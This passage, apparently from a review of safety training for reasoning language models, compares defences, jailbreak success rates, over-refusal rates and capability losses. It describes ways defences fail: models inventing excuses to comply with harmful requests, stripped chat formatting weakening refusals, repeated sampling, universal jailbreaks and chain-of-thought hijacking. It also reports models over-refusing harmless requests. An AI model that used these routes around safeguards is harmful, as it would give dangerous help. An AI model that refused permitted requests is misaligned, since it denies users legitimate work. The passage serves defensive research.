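Rewriting recovered some ability with every dataset, but a loss of 9 to 16 points remained. With DirectRefusal, it also made the model more vulnerable to disguised requests. With s1.1-32B, rewriting likewise raised the reasoning score from 47.0% to 60.1% but lowered the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak from 91.6% to 82.0%. Part of the recovered ability may therefore come from weaker safety training.

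Rewriting helped STAR-1 least, which fits the mismatch account poorly unless STAR-1's traces were already close to the model's own style. Yet training on STAR-1 lowered this model's score by 17 points, compared with three for Wang and colleagues' model of the same size. Xie and colleagues used a higher learning rate, which may explain the difference as much as the starting model does.

Xie and colleagues also varied the mismatch directly. As they added more unmodified DirectRefusal examples, the model's answers to MATH-500 problems became less like the original model's, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. With the total fixed at 600 examples, raising the rewritten share from zero to 100% increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The second experiment is good evidence that rewriting helps. The link between similarity and accuracy is weaker evidence about the cause, since a model that gets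 worse at mathematics will also answer less like the original.

A further test used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory. With rewritten DirectRefusal data, the model scored 59.2% on reasoning and gave safe answers 98.7% of the time, so the tax disappeared. With the original data, it scored 58.0% on reasoning but became no safer. Training on the original data seems to have had almost no effect, since five of the model's eight scores are identical to those from before training, so we can learn little about rewriting from this comparison.

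### Traces that the model writes itself

ThinkSafe fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning traces instead of outside ones. Lee and colleagues add an instruction to each harmful request, telling a frozen copy of the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The copy writes a trace and a refusal. It answers harmless prompts without the instruction. A guard model removes anything unsafe, and the researchers fine-tune the model on what remains, with the instruction deleted.

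The instruction is necessary because answers sampled without it yield too little useful training data. In one comparison, Lee and colleagues sampled five answers per request without the instruction and kept a request only if all five were safe. A request that the model answers safely half the time is kept only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so most of the remaining requests were ones the model already answered safely. Training on them didn't make Qwen3-8B safer.

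The method has a mathematical rationale. Let *p* be the model's original distribution of answers to a prompt, α the probability that an answer passes the safety filter, and *p*⁺ the distribution of its own answers that pass. For any distribution *r* of acceptable training answers,

KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log α + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺),

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is unavoidable. It is about 1.39 if the model answers a prompt safely 25% of the time, and 0.01 if it does so 99% of the time. The second term is zero only if the training answers follow the model's own distribution of safe answers. Another model's traces normally add to it, and so does ThinkSafe's instruction, though Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how much. They also point out that this distance alone does not determine benchmark scores.

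Tests on four Qwen3 models and three DeepSeek-distilled models used eight answers per question to reduce noise. Average reasoning scores across the seven models rose by 1.1 points with ThinkSafe, but fell by 0.9 points with STAR-1 and by 1.5 points with either SafeChain or DirectRefusal.

ThinkSafe's gains are less reliable than they look. The largest was 3.5 points, for the smallest DeepSeek model, and most of it came from the 30 AIME problems. On Qwen3-8B, all six defences compared raised the GPQA score by between 7 and 11 points, including SafePath, which barely changed the model's safety. The original Qwen3-8B scored lower on GPQA than the 4-billion-parameter version, so the baseline was probably too low. Without GPQA, ThinkSafe's gain on Qwen3-8B almost disappears. The results support the claim that ThinkSafe preserves ability, but not that safety training improves it.

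Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and a DeepSeek-distilled model of similar size write training data for each other. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on the DeepSeek model's data. This is the strongest evidence that the source of the traces matters, but the DeepSeek model was also the weaker reasoner, and training on a weaker model's traces can reduce accuracy apart from any mismatch.

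The second finding fits the account less well, because unfamiliar traces do not always lower reasoning scores. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a value of 1 means the text is perfectly predictable. For Qwen3-1.7B, the STAR-1 data had a perplexity of 7.35 and ThinkSafe's had 1.55. But STAR-1 left that model's reasoning score unchanged at about 65%, while ThinkSafe lowered it by half a point.

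The DirectRefusal results suggest that the training method matters at least as much as the training data. Training on this dataset lowered scores by 30.9 points in Huang and colleagues' experiment and 39.3 in Xie and colleagues', but by no more than 4.7 in that of Lee and colleagues, who trained every model with LoRA instead of adjusting all the parameters. The LoRA training still worked, reducing the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 54.0% to 0.6%. The starting models differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that training on DirectRefusal doesn't always cause a large drop in scores.

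### Extra tokens and delay

Accuracy scores don't measure the overhead of additional reasoning. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token safety analysis delays the answer by ten seconds. If the model does this for every prompt, most of the delay falls on people with harmless requests. Answer-Then-Check had this problem until its developers trained the model to skip the check on ordinary questions. Defences that interrupt the model can add more overhead. Progressive self-reflection, for example, needs 100 checks for a 3,200-token trace.

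Long traces can also lower a benchmark score without any loss of ability. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the trace and answer together. This limit may be why s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro before safety training, half the score of a chat model of the same size. Under such a limit, training that lengthens traces will appear to harm reasoning, and training that shortens them may look better than it is.

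Some papers report how long safety training takes. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B on eight GPUs in about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, which has longer traces. For Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe took about three hours, including data generation, while reinforcement learning (RL) took 21. The RL model was less safe, but its reasoning score was 45.7%, compared with 44.0% for ThinkSafe and 45.0% before training. When Lee and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless prompts, ThinkSafe's reasoning score rose to 45.5% and the model became safer. Training with the penalty took three and a half hours.

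### Long tasks and agents

GSM8K, MMLU, MATH-500 and HumanEval all test single, self-contained answers. An agent has to choose tools, read the results and continue for many steps, so a loss that looks minor on these benchmarks can become large over a whole task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent cannot recover from errors, it completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, it completes the task only about 60% of the time.

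Two 2026 studies found losses of this kind, though neither tested a reasoning-based defence. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign, a dataset of 18,749 examples that mixes refusals of harmful agent tasks with successful tool use on harmless ones. Safe behaviour on their own benchmark rose from 44.1% to 91.4%. But the success rate on BFCL Multi-Turn, where an agent must bring a simulated system to the correct final state over several turns, fell from 64% to 17%. Accuracy on API-Bank, a test of correct tool calls, fell from 86% to 65%.

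The AgentAlign paper had reported almost no loss of usefulness, measured on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, an agent safety benchmark. Sun, Liu and Weng consider those tasks easier and less realistic, and they attribute the losses to a learned habit of avoiding tools.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, studied defences that train models to resist prompt injection. In single-turn tests, these defences rejected over 90% of attacks and fewer than 5% of harmless inputs. But on 97 multi-step tasks, one of them, SecAlign, lowered the completion rate from 86.6% to 63.9% for a Llama model and from 50.5% to 1.0% for Mistral-7B. Many failures came at the first step, before the agent had read any outside text that might contain an attack. Mistral's average number of steps per task rose from 6.1 to 9.9, mostly because it kept retrying until it reached the ten-step limit.

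The completion rates may understate the damage. In every case, completed tasks and timeouts add up to 100%, so a task that ended early with a wrong result apparently counts as complete. This would explain how another defence, StruQ, produced an invalid first action on 69% of tasks and still "completed" 80% of tasks with the Llama model. The loss is not inevitable, though, since Meta's version of SecAlign scored 85.6%, one point below the Llama baseline.

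It is still unclear whether safety reasoning causes similar losses in agents. Lee and colleagues tested ThinkSafe only on single-turn prompts and left agents to future work. Wang, Qin and colleagues reported tool-use scores, but without a baseline from before safety training.

### Reported changes in ability

The table shows the main results. Each score is an average over the benchmarks used in its paper, so only changes in score can be compared between rows, and only roughly.

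| Safety training | Models | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 32.5% | −30.9 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 56.3% | −7.1 |
| DirectRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 57.8% | 18.5% | −39.3 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 57.8% | 48.7% | −9.1 |
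| STAR-1 (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 57.8% | 40.7% | −17.1 |
| STAR-1 (Wang and colleagues) | Five DeepSeek-distilled models | 61.2% | 60.1% | −1.1 |
| STAR-1, LoRA (Lee and colleagues) | Seven Qwen3 and DeepSeek-distilled models | 64.4% | 63.5% | −0.9 |
| DirectRefusal, LoRA (Lee and colleagues) | Same seven | 64.4% | 62.9% | −1.5 |
| ThinkSafe, LoRA (Lee and colleagues) | Same seven | 64.4% | 65.5% | +1.1 |

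The average losses for Answer-Then-Check and SAVeR² were also small, at under five points, and RECAP slightly raised its model's score on MATH-500.

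## Studies of where safety reasoning breaks down

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often a defence fails, but not where the reasoning went wrong. To find the point of failure, researchers have read reasoning traces, measured models' internal activity, and changed single steps to see whether the answer changed. Their explanations lead to different predictions about which attacks will succeed. Only experiments that change something can show what causes a harmful answer, since reading traces and measuring activity show only what tends to accompany one.

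### Failure to recognise harm

Strong jailbreaks may work by keeping a model from noticing a danger, which leaves it unable to reason about that danger. The argument for this rests largely on a repair that worked for plain harmful requests but was much less effective for jailbreaks.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared three DeepSeek-distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. In each layer of the chat models, they identified a refusal direction, which is a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. They did this by switching off the 200 attention heads (components that move information between words) that contributed most to refusing, and recording how the activity changed. These directions also influenced refusals in the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Adding them to the model's activity lowered its attack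 success rate on one set of harmful requests from 45% to 21%, while subtracting them raised it to 75%.

Yang and colleagues then calculated the strength of the refusal signal at each position *t* in the text:

*Sₜ* = (1/*L*) Σ *h*ₗ,ₜ · *v*ₗ.

Here *L* is the number of layers, *h*ₗ,ₜ is the activity in layer *l*, and *v*ₗ is that layer's refusal direction. While the models read a harmful request, the reasoning models' signal still partly matched the chat models' signal. At the first output token, the signal dropped sharply in the reasoning models but stayed high in the chat models. The researchers call this drop "onset refusal collapse". It fits the finding by Ri and colleagues that a probe can often predict a refusal from the first token.

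Other measurements make it less clear that the drop explains harmful answers. The gap between the reasoning and chat models, relative to the signal's average strength, widened by 189% for the 8-billion-parameter pair but by only 20% for the 7-billion-parameter pair. Yet the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was less safe, with an ASR of 49% on StrongREJECT's plain requests, compared with 37% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's signal also dropped on harmless requests. Nearly all traces began with a word such as "Okay", including those that ended in a refusal.

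Changing the first token gave stronger evidence. Forcing the trace to begin with "Safety" lowered the ASR on StrongREJECT to 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Adding the refusal direction at that position, without any text, lowered it to 15% and 7%. The start of the trace clearly affects the outcome, but these results don't prove that the natural drop causes harmful answers, because adding a refusal signal might make almost any model refuse more often.

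Yang and colleagues used this finding to design a repair, SafeToken, which places one artificial token between the prompt and the trace. Training adjusts only the roughly 4,000 numbers that represent this token, using 1,000 examples prepared the same way as STAR-1's. A token trained the same way but placed before the prompt did not reduce the ASR. The table compares SafeToken with full STAR-1 training.

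| Model | ASR, plain requests | ASR, GCG | ASR, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama, 8B | 37.3% | 62.0% | 50.8% | 5.2% |
| with SafeToken | 2.2% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| with STAR-1 | 0.3% | 3.8% | 7.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 43.5% | 39.8% | 1.6% |
| with SafeToken | 0.0% | 8.3% | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| with STAR-1 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 44.8% |

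SafeToken almost eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but about a quarter of the jailbreaks still worked on the Llama model. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks act earlier, by distorting the model's judgement of whether the request is harmful. SafeToken would then help only when the model recognises that a request is harmful but would otherwise answer it. If so, disguising requests with ciphers or fiction should defeat any defence that only strengthens refusal at the start of the trace.

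This explanation is a conjecture, because the researchers did not measure how the models judged harm under attack. It also fits GCG less well than WildJailbreak, since a GCG suffix leaves the harmful request in plain words. STAR-1 did much better against both attacks after training on similar data. A single token may be too small a change to protect a model against unfamiliar prompts.

SafeToken maintained or raised scores on MATH-500, but it lowered MMLU scores by about four points for two of the three models and lowered Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA's science questions by 7.5 points.

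*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* describes SafeThink, a defence that uses a separate guard model to detect harm instead of relying on the reasoning model to do so. The guard model scores each reasoning step. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink discards the step, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the reasoning model generate the step again. The researchers tested SafeThink on open-weight reasoning models that accept images, using four fixed sets of jailbreaks. The average ASR fell from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, stayed at 63.5%. Opening every trace with SafePath's reminder lowered the ASR only to 31.8%.

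Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. In another test, the researchers sampled up to 20 versions of the next step and kept the safest one. With the inserted words, two samples were enough to reach the threshold, but without them even the safest version stayed below it. This is causal evidence that the models could still reason safely under a jailbreak but almost never did so without help.

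SafeThink's success is compatible with Yang and colleagues' conjecture, because the guard model may supply judgement that the jailbroken model lacks, but it does not test the conjecture, because the jailbroken models might have recognised the harm and continued anyway. An attack that also misleads the guard should get through. The researchers chose the inserted words using 500 separate samples from the same four benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence about new kinds of attack. The main tests also leave out harmless requests that look suspicious, which a guard could cause the model to refuse.

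### Recognised harm, overridden

Many models write in their trace that a request is harmful and then answer it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) gave StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests, undisguised, to nine open-weight models that had learned to reason mostly from harmless problems in mathematics, science or code. These models had ASRs between 60% and 95%, while the chat models they came from had ASRs below 5%. The reasoning models' rates are so high partly because the judge counted an answer as harmful if it contained even one useful detail.

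In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the trace contained at least one sentence that argued for complying, for example on the assumption that the user was a security professional, that the question was hypothetical, or that the act was legal in another country. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model generates the kind of excuse that an attacker would normally provide. They found none of the common self-jailbreaking phrases in the 1,000 training examples for one of the models, s1.1, so it did not copy them from there.

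In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace also identified the request as harmful or illegal. This figure is high partly because the judge's instructions defined self-jailbreaking as finding excuses for a request that the model clearly understands to be harmful. In a separate test, three models correctly labelled 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe, but all of these requests were harmful, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

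Yong and Bach next tested whether the excuses affect the model, using 102 cases they had labelled by hand. When a trace reached a self-jailbreaking sentence, they kept everything before it and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer argued for complying. They then measured two internal directions, one for compliance and one for the request's perceived harmfulness.

The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. The replacements changed neither score by more than 0.2. This is good causal evidence that the excuses alter the model's internal state, but it does not show how often they change the answer.

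In a second experiment, the researchers artificially raised perceived harm immediately after the self-jailbreaking sentence and measured the effect on the model's answers. Without this intervention, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the harmful request. Stronger interventions produced more refusals, so perceived harm can determine whether the model refuses. The experiment used only harmful requests, so it did not test whether the intervention might also make a model refuse harmless ones.

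If this account is right, attacks that supply an innocent explanation for the request, such as persuasion, role-play and fictional settings, should work especially well because the model doesn't have to generate one. Yong and Bach found some direct support for this when they added self-jailbreaking sentences from s1.1 to harmful requests. The added sentences raised the attack success rate against the chat model s1.1 is based on and against chat models from other families.

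Yong and Bach fixed this by including 50 safety reasoning examples from STAR-1 in the original training. They retrained s1.1-7B, starting from its chat model, on these examples and the same 1,000 reasoning problems, and did the same with a Llama model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) without and with the 50 examples.

| Attack | s1.1-7B, without | s1.1-7B, with | Llama 8B, without | Llama 8B, with |
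|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| Simple adaptive attack | 85.4% | 14.3% | 87.2% | 16.7% |
| Past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| Prefilled response | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The 50 examples contained no jailbreaks, so all of these attacks were unseen. Yong and Bach took the attacks from earlier work and do not describe adapting any of them to the repaired models. The ASR fell by at least 69 percentage points in every row, but WildJailbreak still succeeded about a fifth to a quarter of the time. Yong and Bach report a similar rate, 21.4%, for a Llama model trained on the full STAR-1 dataset, which has 20 times as many examples. More examples of plain harmful requests therefore seem unlikely to stop the remaining WildJailbreak attacks.

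The repaired s1.1 model kept its scores on MATH-500 and GPQA, but the researchers report no test of over-refusal. About 37% of its safe responses still had a self-jailbreaking sentence in the trace. The repair evidently works even when these sentences remain, because they lead to compliance less often than before.

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several reasoning models on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and used a judge model to check whether each reasoning trace identified a risk. Nearly 80% of the harmful answers they analysed came after the model had recognised the harm. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%.

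These shares are higher than Yong and Bach's partly because Mao and colleagues use a broader definition. In 57% to 59% of their cases, the model decided a warning was enough and then answered the request, a category Yong and Bach do not have. In another 37% to 41%, the model reinterpreted the request as innocent. The remaining 2% to 5% involved faulty logic in complicated prompts.

Yang and colleagues attribute SafeToken's weakness to jailbreaks preventing the model from recognising the risk. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that most traces name the risk, since both teams used WildJailbreak. Both could be right if recognition comes several sentences into the trace, too late to affect a token at the start. Recognition may also depend on the attack. When Fu and colleagues split requests into fragments, a model at low reasoning effort usually did not identify the harm at all.

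Mao and colleagues' diagnosis is correlational. It relies on a judge's reading of the reasoning trace, and a concern stated there may not have influenced the model. Three graduate students who classified 50 cases by hand scored between 86% and 92%, so the categories are reasonably clear but not exact.

Chain-of-Guardrails corrects the part of a reasoning trace where the model reverses its earlier judgement. It divides the trace into recognising the risk, analysing it and choosing a response. One version, Safety Recomposition, keeps the model's original recognition of the risk and rewrites the other two parts. The other, Safety Backtrack, keeps the whole flawed trace and adds a check that finds the mistake. Training then covers only the check and the answer, so that the model does not learn the flawed reasoning. The training prompts were 15,000 harmful requests. The table gives results for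 Qwen3-32B, with reasoning scores averaged over four benchmarks.

| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, PAIR | ASR, GCG | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 80.4% | 23.0% | 85.8% |
| STAR-1 | 16.8% | 35.4% | 3.0% | 77.0% |
| SafeKey | 7.3% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 75.0% |
| Safety Backtrack | 8.8% | 23.2% | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Safety Recomposition | 3.2% | 17.1% | 2.0% | 84.9% |

Both versions kept most of the model's reasoning ability, which fits the earlier evidence that traces in a model's own words do less damage. PAIR remained the most successful attack against both. The self-jailbreaking account predicts this, because PAIR often places the request in an invented scenario that makes it seem legitimate.

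The success of Chain-of-Guardrails is limited evidence for the self-jailbreaking diagnosis. SafeKey did better against PAIR, although it was not designed to correct self-jailbreaking. Chain-of-Guardrails also used 15 times as many training requests as STAR-1, which could explain some of its advantage. The main results do not include over-refusal, a likely side effect of training only on harmful requests.

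### Refusals tied to surface cues

A model can also refuse harmful requests because of superficial cues rather than the harm itself. Wang, Qin and colleagues had suspected that refusal training teaches models to rely on such cues. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied whether safety training does the same to reasoning models. It examined formatting, meaning the markers and standard text that chat software puts around a user's words. It also examined vocabulary such as "exploit", which appears in many harmful requests but also in ordinary questions about computer security.

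Researchers tested the formatting cue by removing the formatting and leaving the request unchanged. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this raised the attack success rate on StrongREJECT requests combined with two jailbreak methods from 1% to 22% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and from 0% to 7% after ordinary reinforcement learning (RL). This is causal evidence that formatting affects refusals, and it suggests that people who run an open-weight model themselves can weaken its defences by changing the format.

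The safety training may not be the only source of this dependence. Even without Liu and colleagues' training, Qwen3-4B's ASR rose from 7% to 35% on the same test. Any chat model may behave less reliably when its input lacks the usual formatting.

DeShortcut-Align tries to separate cues from intent in three stages. The first finds the words that most affect a refusal. It takes a harmful request and the model's refusal, masks one word *xᵢ* of the request, and calculates how much the probability of the refusal changes:

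score(*xᵢ*) = | (1/*n*) Σ [log *P*(*yₜ* | *xᵢ* masked) − log *P*(*yₜ* | full request)] |.

The sum covers the *n* tokens *yₜ* of the refusal, and the reasoning trace stays the same. If masking a word lowers the probability of each refusal token from 0.9 to 0.3, the word's score is about 1.1, and the score is zero if the probabilities do not change.

A high score does not prove that a word is a superficial cue, because masking a word such as the name of a weapon may change the refusal by removing the harmful part of the request. The second stage separates superficial cues from words that make the request harmful. GPT-4o writes harmless requests that keep the high-scoring words but reverse the purpose, for example by asking how to defend a system instead of how to attack it. The training then rewards helpful answers to these requests, so a model that refuses whenever it sees the words loses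 reward.

The third stage deals with formatting. During training, the method prevents the model from attending to the formatting tokens and trains it to produce the same safe response without them. In RL, this applies only to responses that a judge has rated safe.

Liu and colleagues tested the resulting model on three attacks that were not in the training data. They compared it with several methods, including RealSafe-R1, which fine-tunes DeepSeek models on safe reasoning traces. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for 7-billion-parameter models, calculated from the published defence success rates.

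| Training | PAIR | GCG | TAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1 | 6% | 11% | 2% | 6.3% |
| STAR-1 | 16% | 16% | 8% | 13.3% |
| Ordinary SFT | 30% | 8% | 14% | 17.3% |
| DeShortcut-Align, SFT | 14% | 5% | 6% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary RL | 4% | 16% | 2% | 7.3% |
| DeShortcut-Align, RL | 0% | 5% | 2% | 2.3% |

The RL version had the lowest average, and the SFT version beat STAR-1 but not RealSafe-R1. If models refuse because of alarming words, PAIR and TAP should work well, since they can reword the request, and GCG should do worse, since it keeps the original words. The results for ordinary SFT fit this prediction, but with ordinary RL, GCG was four times as successful as PAIR, so reliance on alarming words cannot explain all the failures.

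The researchers conclude that their model judges harmful intent instead of relying on surface cues, but low ASRs could also come from general caution. On three sets of harmless requests, the DeShortcut-Align RL model refused 31.0% on average, far less than the 74.3% after ordinary RL but well above the original model's 1.7%. The SFT version refused less often than the ordinary SFT model but was also less resistant to jailbreaks, with an ASR on WildJailbreak of 24% compared with 15%.

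The best evidence that both cues influence the model comes from removing parts of the method. Without the harmless requests, the RL model refused 70.0% of harmless prompts, but removing formatting changed its attack success rate by only 2.6 points on average. Without the formatting stage, over-refusal stayed low at 28.7%, but the average change in attack success rate rose to 12.9 points. Each stage mainly fixed the problem it was meant to fix.

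Including the harmless requests reduced over-refusal more than choosing the right words did. In the SFT experiments, over-refusal fell from 48.7% to 35.3% when the researchers chose the words at random, and to 28.0% when they used the scores to choose them.

DeShortcut-Align also preserved more general ability than ordinary RL. The 7-billion-parameter model originally averaged 67.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 63.9% after ordinary RL and 65.8% after DeShortcut-Align. A 14-billion-parameter model's average rose by 1.7 points, but nearly all of that gain came from MMLU.

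### Harmful answers that resemble the original model

Training on safety reasoning may add new behaviour without fully replacing the old. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* followed the steps of deliberative alignment to train six chat models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on safety traces generated by seven reasoning models (1.5 to 70 billion parameters).

A safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts than smaller ones, but their students' attack success rates did not follow the same order. A teacher that shared its student's original model was not always a good match either. The differences persisted after RL, so developers can't choose a teacher by its size or its own safety alone.

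A weak teacher could also greatly reduce the student's general ability. When the smallest teacher wrote the traces, the 14-billion-parameter student's general ability, measured with GSM8K and part of MMLU, fell by 48% to 57%. Lee and colleagues had seen a similar effect with traces from a weaker reasoner.

Many students were also inconsistent, giving both safe and unsafe answers to the same harmful prompt when the researchers sampled eight answers to each. In a significant fraction of the cases where a single answer was harmful, more than half of the eight were safe. An attacker can exploit this by repeating the prompt. If a model answers a prompt safely 75% of the time, eight tries have about a 90% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

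The researchers then looked for something that distinguished the safe answers from the unsafe ones, and compared each student with the chat model it came from. They fed the same prompt and answer to both models and calculated the cosine similarity of their internal representations at the final token:

similarity = (*h_student* · *h_original*) / (‖*h_student*‖ ‖*h_original*‖).

A similarity of 1 means the two representations point in the same direction. Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity than safe ones. The two models' word probabilities were also closer on unsafe answers, though this difference was less clear. The researchers concluded that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model. If so, jailbreaks that worked before the safety training should be the most likely to keep working after it.

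This evidence is correlational, and style could also explain it. The training teaches students to refer to safety rules and refuse in a format the original model never used, so their safe answers would differ from the original model's usual answers even if the unsafe ones had some other cause. Yong and Bach's results also make it less likely that unsafe answers to plain requests simply survived from the original model. Two of the students came from chat models that complied with fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's requests in their tests, so those models had little harmful behaviour of that kind to pass on. A more direct test would check whether each student fails on the same prompts as its original model.

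The researchers had the student write eight answers to each prompt and used the similarity score to return the one least similar to the original model. Averaged over all the teacher and student pairs, this lowered the ASR by 28.2% on DAN (a set of role-play jailbreaks), 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT, compared with a single answer. After RL, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. Choosing the answer in which the student was most confident raised the ASR on all three, which suggests that students were more certain of their harmful answers than of their safe ones.

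Scores fell by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU, though the paper describes the loss of ordinary ability as minimal. Choosing one of the eight answers at random lowered scores by only 1.6% and 1.0%, so most of the loss comes from the selection rule. A version that used word probabilities instead of internal representations lowered them by 29.8% and 36.4%. Similarity to the original model therefore seems to mark correct answers as well as harmful ones, so it is a poor signal of harm on its own.

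The score also depends on which layer of the model supplies the representations. The main results use layer 12. With the best layer for each model and benchmark, ASR fell by 42% to 56%, and ability improved instead of falling. But the researchers identified those layers from the test results, so these figures are an upper limit on what the method could achieve. Someone using it in practice would have to choose a layer in advance and generate eight answers to every prompt.

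## Tests of deployed models and attackers who adapt

Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) reported so far come from prompts prepared before the test. Real attackers can read a refusal, change the prompt and try again, so a low ASR on a fixed set is weak evidence that a defence will stop them.

Fixed test sets also become too easy. When testing GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the StrongREJECT examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely.

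### How success adds up over repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

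A defence that stops 99% of attempts will therefore probably fail against someone who tries 100 times.

Attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the success rate. Some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others, and repeating an attack on the hard ones may achieve little. In the prompt-injection tests of GPT-5.6-Terra at low reasoning effort, the success rate for single attempts implies 88% for ten independent ones, but the measured figure was 48.4%. An attacker who learns from each refusal raises *p* over successive attempts, and the formula then gives too low a figure.

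Independence fails most completely with a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all harmful requests in some area. The attacker has to find it only once. If the search took ten hours and the method then worked on 1,000 requests, the attacker would have spent an average of 36 seconds searching per request.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported ASRs near zero for the majority. The six defences that worked through prompts or further training did not use safety reasoning, so the result is mainly a warning about how researchers test defences. One of the six, Circuit Breakers, uses representation rerouting. Wang, Qin and colleagues found that this method beat guideline-based reasoning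 on some fixed attacks, but it may not keep that lead against an attacker who adapts.

Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that a long stretch of harmless reasoning can weaken a model's refusal of a harmful request.

### OpenAI's tests without the outer safeguards

The jailbreak benchmarks in OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) used known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes harder tests, which OpenAI ran on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards used in production.

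One test used a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. Other language models wrote the prompts after being told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data, to check whether Astra's resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI reports high refusal rates. In a separate account of Astra's cyber safeguards, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of the time on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

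OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison on the fixed set favours the new model, because attackers built the prompts to defeat older ones. If the cyber tests used the same kind of prompt, the 32.5-point gap overstates how much harder Astra is to jailbreak for someone who writes prompts to defeat it.

OpenAI's other test comes closer to a direct attack. An attacker model exchanges messages with Astra over several turns and changes strategy in response to its answers. OpenAI scores Astra according to how many attempts the attacker gets. With *n* attempts, Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. Astra did better than earlier models, and the attackers differed considerably from those used in training. Still, the attackers came from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker, so OpenAI again chose both the defence and the attack.

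Gray Swan, which runs the jailbreaking arena where OpenAI tested o3-mini, supplied an outside test, though of prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. It used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. The estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal test of similar attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of them. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be only about 3%, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist. But they were a fixed set, and nobody had adapted them to Astra.

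According to the system card, Astra also refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and handled more harmful ones safely. The card describes the harmless requests as sensitive or easy to misinterpret. It does not report a separate refusal rate for harmless requests written like jailbreaks, on which some trained defences became overcautious. Over-refusal may also depend on the user, because OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk.

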